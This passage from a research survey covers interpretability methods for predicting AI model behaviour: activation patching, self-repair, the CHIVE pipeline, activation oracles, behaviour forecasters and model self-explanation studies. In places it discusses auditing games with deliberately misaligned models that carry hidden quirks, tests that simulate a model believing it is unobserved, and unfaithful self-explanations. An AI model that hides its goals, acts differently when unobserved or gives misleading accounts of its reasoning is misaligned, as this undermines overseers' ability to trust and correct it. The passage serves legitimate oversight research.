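Distributed alignment search often found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways affected individual neurons, 81–100% of the search's successes came mainly from those pathways. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen then penalised the search for unusual activity in later layers. This cut the share of such successes from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not work when they barred the search from the directions the model actually used: the search succeeded less often,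 but at least 92% of its remaining pronoun successes still came mainly from the planted pathways.

In the models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. One exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that excluded the main natural directions. About 30% of its successes at choosing "is" or "are" depended heavily on out-of-range neurons, although it is not known whether these successes used the wrong mechanism. The low rate for standard edits is some evidence that the problem is uncommon, but the same check caught at most 2.6% of planted wrong-mechanism successes that involved only unusual combinations.

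### Compensation and interaction

An edit can also mislead when every copied activation is natural, because the rest of the model may respond to the mismatch. For example, later components may compensate for the edit, which is called self-repair. GPT-2 completes the sentence about Mary and John using main heads, which copy the correct name, and backup heads, which earlier researchers found by disabling the main ones. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured how much some of these backups contributed to the logit difference between the names. One contributed 0.05 while the main heads were intact and 0.31 once they were disabled. Another's contribution changed from −0.36, which favoured the wrong name, to +0.24.

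However, three of the four backup heads that most resembled the main heads contributed about the same amount in both conditions. Where self-repair does occur, a component can matter even if editing it barely changes the output. The edit may also trigger self-repair that the altered prompt would not, because the main heads would still be working under that prompt.

Self-repair is one form of interaction between a component and the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on its size:

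|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × C.

Here δ_M is the change in the patched component's activation between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that reaches the later layers by other routes. C measures how sharply the later computation curves in the region between the two runs. If the computation is linear there, C is zero and so is the interaction. If both changes double and C stays the same, the limit on the interaction quadruples.

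One main head in layer 9 shows how large interactions can be. Copying its activation from the original run into the altered run raised the logit difference by 2.58. Copying the altered activation into the original run lowered it by only 0.29, because other heads in that run could compensate for most of its contribution.

The researchers ranked all the heads by each kind of patch and compared the two rankings. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation was 0.996 when the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the Mary and John task, it was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when the altered prompt contained no repeated name. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with no repeated name was only 0.15.

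Distance may not fully explain the drop on the name task, because removing the repetition also removes what some of the heads detect. In a more direct test, the researchers gradually moved the activations of six heads from one prompt's values to the other's. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, which supports the role of distance. A patch between two nearly identical prompts is therefore easier to interpret than one that simulates adding a long document.

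### Maps that fit any algorithm

Arad and colleagues' warning about flexible functions has a theoretical counterpart. Grant and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough non-linear map between activations and variables can align any network with any algorithm. A perfect score with such a map would then be no evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

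For example, suppose a model has memorised the answers to a set of sums and never computes a carry. A flexible map could still match each sum's activation to the correct carry, as a lookup table would. If a researcher changed the carry for 17 + 25 from 1 to 0, the map could return the model's activation for another sum whose answer is 32. The output would then match the hypothesis that the model computes a carry. No distance check would detect a problem, because the edited activation would be one the model does produce.

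Testing the map on new sums makes memorisation harder, if they differ enough from the old ones. Running the same search on a network with random weights is a useful control. If the search also succeeds there, its success on the trained model is poor evidence that training produced the variable.

### Keeping edits close to natural activations

One remedy is to use only activations the model has produced. In causal scrubbing, a researcher tests a hypothesis about the model by replacing an activation with one from another prompt that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is correct. If the output changes, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. Liu and Chen describe this resampling as a way to keep tests within the natural distribution, but Grant and colleagues list it among methods that deliberately create divergent activations. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the model has produced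 each resampled part but may never produce the combination, as with the two coordinates from the disc.

Optimal ablation is a method for removing the information an activation carries. Setting an activation to zero or to its average can disrupt later layers just because the value is unusual. Optimal ablation instead uses the replacement value that distorts the output least, so any remaining loss is better evidence that the model needed the information. However, that value may still be unnatural, and the method shares the limits of other forms of removal.

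*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), software for studying reward models, flags patched activations that have a large Mahalanobis distance from natural ones. It then labels them harmful if the patch greatly changes the model's score and harmless if it doesn't. Liu and Chen's results suggest that this distance is an unreliable guide. A small effect on one prompt also doesn't show that an edit is harmless, since the edit could change the answer in another context.

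Penalties like those of Grant and colleagues and of Liu and Chen apply while the edit is being trained. Another option is to move the edited activation afterward to the nearest point that resembles natural activations, although this may undo the intended change. In Grant and colleagues' small network, this move changed the answer back, which showed that the edit's original success had depended on the activation's divergence from natural ones.

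All of these methods need natural activations for comparison. Grant and colleagues' penalty needs examples with the exact combination of values that the edit should create, and the researchers had to generate extra inputs because their dataset contained few. Such examples may not exist if an evaluator wants to imitate a belief that no prompt reliably produces, such as a model's belief that nobody is observing it. Keeping the edit close to activations from other prompts makes the result more typical of the model, but it may also prevent the edit from creating the belief.

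## Predicting the effect of an edit from the transcript or the activations

An evaluator can avoid unnatural activations by working only from the record of one run, which contains the prompt, the response and sometimes the model's activations. From this record, the evaluator predicts whether a given prompt edit would change a given behaviour, without first rerunning the model or intervening on it. Researchers then run the edited prompt to score the prediction.

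The prediction is usually about the population counterfactual, because researchers score it against behaviour rates. You can't tell from one response how often a behaviour occurs, so Karvonen and colleagues also give their predictor the rate under the original prompt.

### Explanations that let people predict

Someone who understands why a model gave an answer should be able to predict its answers to related questions. Counterfactual simulatability therefore judges an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model also answers "yes" for penguins. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about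 eagles was right.

Their test has four steps.

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Another model call generates related questions that the explanation seems to cover.
3. Human judges decide which answer the explanation implies for each new question, and drop the questions for which it implies none. (A language model replaced the judges on one of the two datasets.)
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the judges' predictions.

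If C is the set of remaining questions, h(x\*) the judges' prediction for question x\*, and o(x\*) the model's actual answer, then

precision = (number of questions in C where h(x\*) = o(x\*)) / (number of questions in C).

A second measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in C. It is higher when an explanation covers a wider range of questions.

On yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 84% when it explained after answering and 81% when it reasoned first. In one case, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because Moroccans, for religious reasons, rarely eat pork, then answered "no" when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01).

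Precision alone doesn't show that an explanation helped. Averaged over both models and both kinds of explanation, precision on this dataset was 79.8%, while the models answered 75.9% of the original questions correctly. A judge who ignored the explanations and always predicted the correct answer might have done nearly as well. Measuring the benefit requires comparing predictions made with and without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares people's predictions before and after they see the explanation.

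### Collecting behaviours with known causes

Karvonen and colleagues make the same kind of comparison for tools that read activations. They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline that finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests its causes, because earlier tests had mostly relied on hints that researchers planted.

1. **Sample.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times at temperature 1. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the rest involve system prompts or tools.
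2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of them. For each, it writes a yes/no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
3. **Investigate.** Opus tries 10 to 15 prompt edits to test possible causes. The target model answers each altered prompt 30 times, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applies the same yes/no question to every response.
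4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. Investigations scoring below 8 out of 10 are left out of the evaluation.

Each investigation yields up to four claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The gap between these thresholds means that sampling noise determines few labels. The table applies this rule to some experiments on Gemma's misreading of randomNum(max, min), where the error rate was 87% before any edit.

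| Edit | Error rate | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the parameters a and b | 3% | True |
| Rename them range and offset | 20% | True |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 43% | None |
| Rename them upper and lower | 57% | None |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% | False |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% | False |

The false claims are hard to spot because they come from edits that the investigator thought were worth testing. For example, many people would expect that adding a comment to explain the parameters would correct the error.

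Three filters remove claims that no reader could reasonably predict. One drops claims about vague mechanisms, such as a combination of story details that makes the model choose a certain name for a character. Another has an agent redo each edit from its description and drops the claim if the result doesn't reproduce. The last drops claims whose edits visibly change several things at once. For Gemma-3-27B, the filters and a step that balanced true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

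### Three ways to read activations

Claude Opus 4.8 was the main predictor. It read the transcript and a claim, then gave a probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used one to uncover the secret word from a model trained to give clues to the word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may perform well just by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and answering from that text. Such an oracle would not help a predictor that already has the transcript.

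A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two copies of the target model. The first turns an activation h into a text z, and the second turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average ‖h − ĥ‖², so z has to carry enough information to recover h. In the paper's models, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations, but the descriptions still contained many false details. For example, a description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

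The third tool was a sparse autoencoder. The predictor saw the 15 most active features at each position it chose, with a short description of each.

The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
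| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning. Changing the number of tool calls or token positions made no difference, and neither did an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings.

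### What the tool outputs left out

In one case, the predictor, Opus, used the tools to improve its estimate. Gemma had described an odd expression in some code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, but it was actually a by-product of decompiling. The claim concerned how Gemma would respond to the expression without the surrounding decompiler output. From the transcript alone, Opus gave a 25% chance that the claim was true. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation and never decompilers, which suggested a memorised association, and Opus correctly raised its estimate to 72%.

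In another case, Gemma filled in a missing channel name with "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Opus had leaned slightly towards the right answer before using the autoencoder.

Overall, the tools pushed predictions towards "no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on the others. This shift can't explain the whole result, because AUROC depends only on how the predictor ranks the claims, and lowering every probability by the same amount would leave it unchanged. If the tool had improved the ranking, AUROC would have risen despite the shift.

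The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims for which the edit did change the behaviour. For only 3 of these (0.6%) did the predictor read a description that gave the feature as a cause of the behaviour. Only 0.02% of the descriptions did so. Reading the descriptions for every token in the transcript, instead of the tokens the predictor chose, raised the share of claims with such a description to only 1.2%.

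The autoencoder's training makes this less surprising. A description containing "parameters named max and min" and "range from 2 to 9" may be enough to reconstruct an activation, and adding that the first caused the second might not improve the reconstruction. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by only 0.001.

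### Training a model on the measured effects

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each example was one of the model's own transcripts followed by a question about whether a claim was true, which the model learned to answer yes or no.

Both models improved substantially on new investigations, including some from simulated safety tests that were unlike the training conversations. On every set, they came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcript. Without the quality filters, the trained models outperformed Opus by 0.015 and 0.033. Their advantage was largest for behaviours with vague causes, perhaps because training had taught them tendencies that a reader couldn't work out from one transcript.

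The models also improved on hint tests, which were not part of their training. In one, a user asked who was in the wrong in a personal dispute and gave an opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it wasn't. The larger model still predicted a change far too rarely, in only 11% of the cases where its verdict did change.

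Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations' confident claims about the effects of particular edits were often wrong.

A model could learn to predict its own behaviour from examples, as an outsider would, or by using privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated the test with claims about Llama. A model with privileged access should predict its own behaviour better than the other model can, but neither did. Karvonen and colleagues note that Li and colleagues did find an advantage with the same two models in a hint test. They suggest that on more varied behaviour, both models may still be learning how the target generally behaves. Their result is evidence that this training doesn't depend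 on privileged access, but it doesn't rule out that more training could make use of it.

### Forecasting the effect of a deletion

For models that reason at length before answering, Levy and colleagues train a separate predictor, which they call a behaviour forecaster. It starts as a copy of the target model and learns to predict how much deleting each part of a prompt would reduce the chance of the recorded answer.

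Their prompts are factual claims with a list of evidence, logic puzzles made of short statements, and maths word problems. A segment is one piece of evidence, one statement or one paragraph. They keep only prompts for which the target gives the same answer in at least 70% of ten runs. If c is the share of runs with that answer on the full prompt, and c₋ₛ the share after segment s is deleted, the forecaster has to predict

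effect(s) = (c − c₋ₛ) / c,

limited to values between 0 and 1. If the answer appears in 90% of runs on the full prompt and 45% without the segment, the effect is 0.5. A deletion that makes the answer more common counts as 0.

The forecaster reads the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, followed by the prompt again. The second copy is necessary because these models process text from left to right, so the forecaster reads the first copy before it reaches the reasoning and the answer. At each token of the second copy, a small added network called a head produces a score. The prediction is the average of these scores over a segment, converted to a number between 0 and 1.

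The table shows how well four methods ranked the segments by effect. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0 means no relationship.

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | OLMo-3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.653 | 0.731 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 reading the transcript | 0.522 | 0.690 |
| GPT-5.4 reading the transcript | 0.417 | 0.672 |
| Attention from the answer to each segment | 0.016 | 0.160 |

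The forecaster clearly beats Opus on Qwen, but its lead is small on OLMo, the study's main target (95% interval for the difference: 0.013 to 0.068). It also used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation estimated for the frontier models. Even a forecaster no more accurate than the frontier models would be valuable for checking millions of responses, once the runs needed to train it were done.

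About 72% of the OLMo test segments came from the logic puzzles, so the overall figure mostly reflects one kind of task. On the maths problems alone, the forecaster scored 0.840 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.804.

### Where the forecaster gets its information

Levy and colleagues conclude that the reasoning contains information about future behaviour that ordinary reading does not reveal. They trained several versions of the forecaster for OLMo to find out what it depends on.

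| Version of the forecaster | Rank correlation for deletion effects |
|---|---|
| Prompt, reasoning, answer, prompt again | 0.723 |
| Prompt, answer, prompt again (no reasoning) | 0.714 |
| Prompt, reasoning, answer (no second copy) | 0.578 |
| Prompt only | 0.567 |
| Same architecture with random starting weights | 0.534 |
| Copy of OLMo left unchanged, with only the head trained | 0.245 |

Removing the reasoning lowered the correlation from 0.568 to 0.316 for predicting how often a rerun on the same prompt would give the same answer, but by only 0.009 for predicting deletion effects. The paper claims a substantial drop in accuracy on both tasks, but these results support that only for the first.

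That difference is probably too small to mean anything. Without the second copy of the prompt, the forecaster has to make its predictions before it reaches the reasoning or the answer, so it should have the same useful information as the prompt-only version, yet their scores differ by 0.011. The prompt and the final answer seem to contain nearly everything the forecaster uses to predict the effects of deletions.

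The version with random starting weights reached 0.534, even though it had never learned any language before this training. Much of the achievable score must therefore come from patterns in these datasets, such as which kinds of statement tend to matter in a logic puzzle. A forecaster could learn these patterns without knowing anything about how OLMo works.

Starting the forecaster from OLMo's weights helped, but Levy and colleagues compared this with a random network, not with another trained language model, so the result doesn't show that the forecaster must start from the target model. In Karvonen and colleagues' test of privileged access, a different model learned to predict the target just as well.

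The weakest version left the copy of OLMo unchanged and trained only the head. Its score of 0.245 suggests that a small network can't easily predict deletion effects from the unchanged model's activations. A more powerful network might extract information that this head didn't.

### Forecasts on unfamiliar tasks

Levy and colleagues also tested the forecaster on data unlike its training examples. They trained it on factual claims that didn't involve numbers, then tested it on factual claims that did. The forecaster scored 0.565, compared with 0.463 for Opus and 0.322 for GPT-5.4.

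The forecaster did much worse on entirely new datasets. The next table shows how the forecaster, trained on two datasets, performed on the third before and after further training on it. The last column shows the result of the better of the two frontier models on that dataset in the main comparison.

| New dataset | Before further training | After further training | Better frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
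| Factual claims | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.621 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.649 |
| Maths problems | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.804 |

Before further training, the forecaster did worse on every new dataset than a frontier model not trained for the task. It caught up within about 600 training steps. An evaluator can train the forecaster further for a new kind of prompt if the model being predicted is still available to produce new labels. If the provider has withdrawn that model, existing labels would have to cover similar prompts.

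A forecaster trained on deletions also learned to predict whether the model would have answered differently without a hint. After further training on hints, it scored 0.800 on new hint wordings, compared with 0.768 for Opus and 0.732 for a forecaster trained only on hints. The 610 test responses came from only 122 questions, so the small lead over Opus is uncertain.

### Reconciling the two studies

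Karvonen and colleagues found that reading activations didn't improve predictions, while Levy and colleagues found that a trained forecaster could outperform frontier models. These results are compatible because the forecaster reads the transcript as text and computes its own activations, without receiving those from the recorded run.

The predictors in the two studies were also trained differently. Levy and colleagues trained their forecaster on thousands of measured deletions from the same kinds of prompt as the test. The activation tools had been trained to describe activations or answer general questions about them, not on the measured effects of edits. When Karvonen and colleagues did train a model on such effects, it too matched a frontier model. Both studies therefore suggest that training on measured outcomes helps. Neither tested an activation reader trained this way, although Karvonen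 and colleagues propose training one on their data.

CHIVE's predictions are also more varied. Deleting one statement from a logic puzzle has a fairly regular effect on a true-or-false answer, but CHIVE's edits include rewording a title and renaming a variable, and its behaviours range from coding errors to the plot of a story. Patterns learned from one investigation are therefore less likely to apply to the next.

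### Implanted and natural behaviours

The same kinds of activation tools have worked well in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and an auditor tries to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with a natural-language autoencoder were better at finding the root cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour than agents without one.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to what the auditor has to find. In the Taboo example, the secret word is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can list the concepts in the activations, cross out those already in the text, and investigate the rest. With a natural behaviour, the cause is usually part of the prompt. The words "max" and "min" appear in the randomNum script, so finding them in the activations doesn't show that they caused the error.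 The auditor would have to learn that they matter more than the surrounding code, which the tools rarely show.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do describe useful results on behaviours that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the response began, so the activations, as in Taboo, contained information that was missing from the text. These descriptions led the researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses.

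Karvonen and colleagues doubt that researchers needed the tool to think of such explanations. They described this behaviour and three others from the same paper to two older Claude models, and asked for five possible causes of each. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This makes the tool less important for generating explanations, but it could still help researchers choose between them. In the Russian case, it pointed to one explanation before the researchers found the faulty data. CHIVE tests whether a tool can help with this choice when all the candidates are features of the prompt.

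### How accurate a prediction could be

An AUROC of 0.81 might be close to the best possible without running the edited prompt, or far below it. The recorded activations come from the original prompt, so they don't show how the model would process words that appear only in the edited one. The effect of those words depends on the model's weights. Someone with the weights could calculate it exactly, but only by running the edited prompt.

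Karvonen and colleagues ban steering and activation patching for a similar reason, since these could approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result. Without interventions, no method is known to reach the highest possible score. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because about 10% of the claims failed to reproduce when an agent carried out the edits again from their descriptions.

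They therefore judge each tool by how much it improves on the transcript alone. This is a fair way to compare tools, but it doesn't show why a tool fails to improve on the transcript. The activations might lack the necessary information, or they might contain it in a form that current tools don't extract. The trained models' small lead over Opus on the unfiltered claims shows that Opus had not reached the limit of what can be predicted there, but a predictor's failure can't establish where that limit is.

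## Asking the model what it would have said

An evaluator can ask the model itself instead of training an outside predictor, and doing so takes only one more message. The evaluator might describe an altered prompt and ask what the model would answer, or ask it to edit the prompt so that its answer would change. The evaluator might also ask why the model answered as it did, and infer from the explanation how it would answer other prompts. Researchers can check each kind of reply by running the model, but a model can pass the check without any self-knowledge.

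| Request | How researchers score the reply | How a reply can score well without self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Predict your answer to an altered prompt | Run the altered prompt and compare | Give the answer most models would give, or always predict no change |
| Edit the prompt so that your answer changes | Run the edited prompt and see whether the answer changes | Make an edit so large that any model's answer would change |
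| Explain your answer | See whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to other prompts | Give the reasons any sensible person would give |

Suppose a hint changes a model's answer to 20 of 100 questions. If the model always predicts "no change", it will be right 80% of the time. Researchers can avoid rewarding this by testing equal numbers of changed and unchanged cases, or by using a score that requires success on both. The G-mean, for example, is the square root of the product of the model's accuracy on changed cases and its accuracy on unchanged cases, so it is zero for a model that never predicts a change. Untrained models do tend to predict no change. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested Qwen3-8B on questions where removing a hint changed about half of its answers. Before training, the model predicted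 a change only 8.6% of the time.

Even when the cases are balanced, a model can still rely on common sense. If someone asks it whether it would still call a patient high-risk at half the age, it can answer from general medical knowledge. Such answers are often right, and may be all an evaluator needs. But they will be wrong when the model behaves oddly, as Gemma did with max and min, and people most want to investigate those cases. To detect self-knowledge, researchers need to compare the model's reply with another model's reply to the same question.

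### Edits that work and edits that are small

A self-generated edit is valid if the model's answer to the edited prompt changes as intended, and minimal if no smaller edit would have worked. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) found that models sometimes struggled to produce an edit. Even when they produced one, their answer to the edited prompt often differed from the intended one.

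To measure minimality exactly, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used tasks with so few possible prompts that they could run them all. In one task, the model saw a person's age and education and predicted whether their income exceeded $50,000, which allowed 1,920 different prompts. The others asked whether a house cost more than $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease. Once they had every answer, the researchers could find the closest prompt that reversed any given one. Their distance measure takes the difference in each feature as a share of that feature's range, then averages over the features. For a valid edit,

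excess distance = d(original, model's edit) − d(original, closest edit that works).

They asked seven models for an edit that would change their answer, and separately for the smallest such edit.

| Measure | Any edit | Smallest edit |
|---|---|---|
| Valid edits on the income task, average of seven models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Edits that matched the closest working edit, all tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
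| OpenAI's o3, excess distance on income | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| o3, excess distance on house prices | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| o3, excess distance on heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 |

An excess distance of 0.50 means that the edit overshot the boundary by half the span of the data. To raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, o3 set every feature to its maximum in 46% of cases. Such an edit would change almost any model's answer, so it reveals nothing about where o3's boundary is.

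The 36.3% may be less bad than it looks, because a model that could predict its decision boundary to within a small error, and made edits just large enough to reach the predicted boundary, would still fall short about half the time. However, Llama 3.3 70B's small edits worked only 15% of the time on house prices, which suggests that it consistently changed too little. The excess distance is measured only for valid edits, so it doesn't show how close the failed edits came to working.

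Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the boundary is unstable, but when they reworded the income task 50 times, 91.4% of Llama's failed edits failed under every wording. The second was that the models don't understand the distance measure, but the three reasoning models picked the closest of four prompts 98–100% of the time.

The researchers also read 30 chains of thought by one of these models, DeepSeek-R1 70B. They found no attempt by the model to predict its own answers, and the model often wrote about the boundary as if it belonged to another model. Telling it to predict its own answer to each candidate edit raised the share of valid edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

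A newer study of ordinary text found better results for large models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models edit film reviews and sentence pairs to reverse their own classifications. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-point rise in the share of edits that worked. Larger models also made more of their changes in passages that people had marked as evidence for the classification.

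Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own predictions, but the trend could instead reflect greater skill at the task. Replacing "terrible" with "great" would reverse almost any competent model's verdict on a review, and the main results don't compare a model's own edits with another model's. When the researchers told models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and agreed better with human judgement, but were less likely to reverse the model's prediction, so edits that look more sensible to people may reveal less about the model.

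### Explanations that help someone predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models. They turned rows of real datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and paired most of them with another row that differed in at most two features. A predictor model saw the first question, the tested model's answer and the second question. It then predicted the answer to the second question, once without the tested model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

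gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% achieves 9 of the 30 possible percentage points, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across the 18 models, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which was 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement.

This result is compatible with the poor results for minimal edits, because minimal edits require more precision. An explanation that cites high cholesterol as a reason for concern helps a predictor guess which way the answer will move for a similar patient. The 2026 study also grouped numbers into broad bands, such as ages 40 to 50. By contrast, a minimal edit has to give the exact cholesterol level at which the answer changes. A model could identify which features matter, and in which direction, without being able to locate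 its decision boundary. The 2026 study also tested mostly newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Even the best explanations achieved slightly more than a third of the possible improvement. Randomness in the answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6%, while a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%.

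About 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

Much of the benefit came from information that another model could also supply. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gain for the top three models in each family.

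| Family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The borrowed explanations provided 88–95% of the benefit. The models' own explanations had a small but statistically clear advantage in every family, of 1.7 to 4.3 points. If predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation, this advantage adds about 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. Part of it may come from models having access to their own written reasoning. The Gemma models, which don't reason before answering, had the smallest advantage.

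### Defending the earlier answer

When a follow-up question asks what the model would have said to a different prompt, the original response is still in the conversation. The model's reply depends on that text too, so it may defend the original response instead of predicting the response to the other prompt.

The same bias could affect the scoring of edits. If the model answers its edited prompt in the same conversation, the context still includes its earlier answer and the instruction to change it. To avoid this, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues ran every edited prompt in a new conversation.

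Having the earlier answer in context while writing the edit may be less of a problem. Kalyvas and colleagues compared three ways of asking for edits and found that asking in the same conversation as the original classification produced the most working edits in 12 of 20 settings, perhaps because the exact instructions the model had been following were still in context.

An evaluator can check predictions for this bias because the population counterfactual does not depend on which response the model gave to the original prompt. Gemma misread randomNum in 26 of 30 responses and read it correctly in the other 4. An evaluator could add the same question to all 30 transcripts, asking how often the model would make the error if the parameters were named a and b. The correct answer is the measured rate of 3%, whichever transcript the question follows. If the predictions differ systematically between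 the 26 transcripts and the 4, the model's own response is influencing its prediction. Because so few responses were correct, it would be better to write a correct or incorrect answer into each transcript as if the model had given it, and see whether the prediction changes.

The simplest way to avoid the bias is to leave the response out and ask about the prompt in a new conversation. This isn't possible when the question is why the model gave a particular response. Mayne, Kang and colleagues randomly varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer. This balances the effect of order but doesn't remove it, because whichever comes first can influence the other.

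### Training models to predict themselves

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked about prompts in new conversations. Each question began "Suppose you were asked the following", quoted a prompt, and asked about a property of the answer, such as its second character or whether it was an even number. If the question had asked for the answer itself, the model could have ignored the hypothetical and answered the quoted prompt. The model had to reply without writing out its reasoning, and the researchers compared its reply with that property of its actual answer at temperature 0.

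Before training, GPT-4o correctly predicted properties of its own responses 32.6% of the time, about the same as always guessing the most common answer. After training on examples of its own behaviour from six datasets, it reached 49.4% on six other datasets. Training didn't help with properties of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story the model would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may internally compute its answer and then read off the property, which would work only for short answers.

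Li and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict the results of experiments on the original model. In some, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. In others, they used activation patching, for example copying an activation from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of". For patching, the trained copy received the prompt, the location of the patch and the new activation, and had to predict whether the output would change and what it would be. It was exactly right in 64.0% of patching cases, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model, and in 83.4% of hint-removal cases.

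Training a model to describe its behaviour can also change that behaviour, which makes the training labels outdated. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change without a cue. In the three tasks, the cue was a suggested exam answer, the first-person or third-person framing of a personal dispute, and the stated role of a user making a request. The labels came from the model before training, and a penalty kept its answers close to the originals.

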